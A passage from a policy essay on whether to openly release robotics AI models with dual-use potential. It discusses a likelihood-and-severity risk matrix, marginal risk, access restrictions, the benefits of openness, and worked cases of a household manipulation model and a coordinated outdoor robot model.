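1. Universities would teach dual-use risk inside ordinary robotics courses, for example while students design a robot, and not only in a separate ethics class.
2. Funders, journals and conferences would ask for risk assessments and reward good ones.
3. The community would screen high-risk papers and restrict access to some code and data.
4. Roboticists would agree on uses that are off limits and write them into their licences.

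One proposed risk assessment scores likelihood and severity from one to three and multiplies the scores. Work with a result of one to three may need only basic precautions, while the highest scores warrant drastic action or no release. The likelihood of misuse depends on the work's subject and how finished it is. Research on swarms is easier to misuse than research on surgical robots, and a tested software package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper.

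The matrix is a useful start, but it doesn't account for other suppliers. A second swarm model would get the same score as the first, even if the first had been publicly available for download for a year. A developer needs the matrix to decide whether the subject is dangerous, and the marginal-risk test to decide whether withholding its own model would help.

Righetti and Boulanin propose that users who want restricted files prove their identity through a trusted source and state their intended use, as customers of gene synthesis companies already do. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a gene synthesis company ships a physical product, so customers have to come back for more, while someone approved to download a model needs to do so only once. Their suggested penalties for breaking the rules, such as revoking access and denying updates, also work best with hosted models.

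All of this would be voluntary, and a laboratory that restricts its model may lose users and citations to one that does not. Conferences and journals could reduce this problem by adopting a common review rule. American and Chinese roboticists compete for places at many of the same conferences, so the rule would affect both countries without a treaty. It would have less influence on a company that publishes mainly to sell chips or robots.

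Six robotics organisations, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, signed an open letter calling for regulation against putting weapons on general-purpose robots. Righetti and Boulanin consider the letter too narrow. They also want the community to keep a record of actual misuse. This would help developers more than another statement of principle, because those planning a staged release could monitor the record.

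### The case for openness

Righetti and Boulanin themselves warn that closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging. It would most clearly harm safety research. Wang and colleagues could compare six models under altered conditions only because anyone could download them. A developer could give selected researchers private access, but it would be choosing who examines its model, and some of the most useful critics might never get access.

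Openness also helps owners keep their robots running. If a maker goes out of business or stops supporting an old product, an owner with the weights can adapt the model to a new camera or gripper. This argument is strongest for expensive robots that outlast the companies that sell them.

Open models also limit what dominant suppliers can charge. A small robot maker that can start from a public model doesn't need to collect tens of thousands of hours of data or accept one company's prices. But open release can strengthen a dominant company in a neighbouring market, as NVIDIA's case suggests. The House chairmen make a similar complaint about China, and note that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

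An open model may be the only one that poorer countries can afford. A university with a few cheap robot arms and a gaming graphics card can study an open model without foreign servers, recurring fees or a fast connection. It can also train the model on local crops, tools and languages that a foreign company has no commercial reason to support.

Not all of these benefits require publishing every model immediately. An owner who needs to repair a ten-year-old robot can use weights released years late, and a university may gain more from a slightly older model with good documentation than from the newest one without it. Safety researchers have a stronger claim to early access, because they can do more good before a model spreads.

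### A household manipulation model

Suppose a company has trained a model that lets a two-armed robot tidy rooms, load dishwashers and fold laundry in homes it wasn't trained in, and no rival has published a model as good.

The main risk is that the model's skill with household objects carries over to assembling weapons. Arms factories can already hire people for such work, so the company might rate the likelihood of serious misuse as low and its severity as medium. Those ratings give a two on Righetti and Boulanin's scale.

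That points to publishing after a short delay. The company could spend two or three months letting outside testers fine-tune the model for tight-tolerance assembly. If they found little improvement over existing models, the company would have no good safety reason to delay further. If a day of demonstrations made the model skilled at assembly, hosted access or encrypted weights would be more sensible at first. Encrypted weights would better suit homes with slow connections and families who don't want video of their kitchens on a company's servers.

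If a rival had already published an equally capable model, the company could release its own after ordinary security checks. Anyone who wanted to misuse such a model would already have access to one. Release would give users a second supplier and let researchers check whether both models failed in the same ways.

A model that also did most other physical work would be a harder case, even with no obvious weapons use, because it could relieve a labour shortage in a country at war. Delaying its release would then be most useful if governments used the time to prepare controls on large shipments of robots.

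### A model for coordinated outdoor robots

Another company has a model that lets a dozen ground robots search rough terrain together. The robots divide the area between them, share what they find and carry on when one breaks down or loses contact. Rescue teams and farmers would want it, and so would an army or armed group planning reconnaissance or an attack.

Here the company might score likelihood as medium and severity as high, giving a score of six, which is high on Righetti and Boulanin's grid. If no rival had published an equally capable model, full publication would be hard to justify, because the model could give small groups an ability they would struggle to build themselves.

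Hosted access suits this model badly because the robots have to work where connections fail. The company could sell encrypted weights on its own robots to rescue services and other checked customers, and let a few outside laboratories test the model on its premises. It could publish the test results and the main failures but keep the training data. Some farms and universities would not get the model. A large state might train its own version within a year or two, so the arrangement would mainly protect against smaller groups.

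If a rival then published a model that appeared equally capable, the company should have an independent laboratory compare the two on the same robots, including with radio links switched off. A public model that coordinates three robots on a sports field does not match one that coordinates twelve in a forest. Unless the comparison showed that the rival's model was as capable, the company's reasons for withholding its weights would still apply.

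If the models matched, withholding the weights would protect very few people, and publishing them could help those who need to build defences or study failures. The company could still hold back whatever the rival's release lacked, such as an improved version, support for more types of robot, or an installer that lets an untrained person set up a group of robots in an afternoon. It should also watch for signs that the rival's file is defective or incomplete, since the case for publishing depends on people being able to use it.
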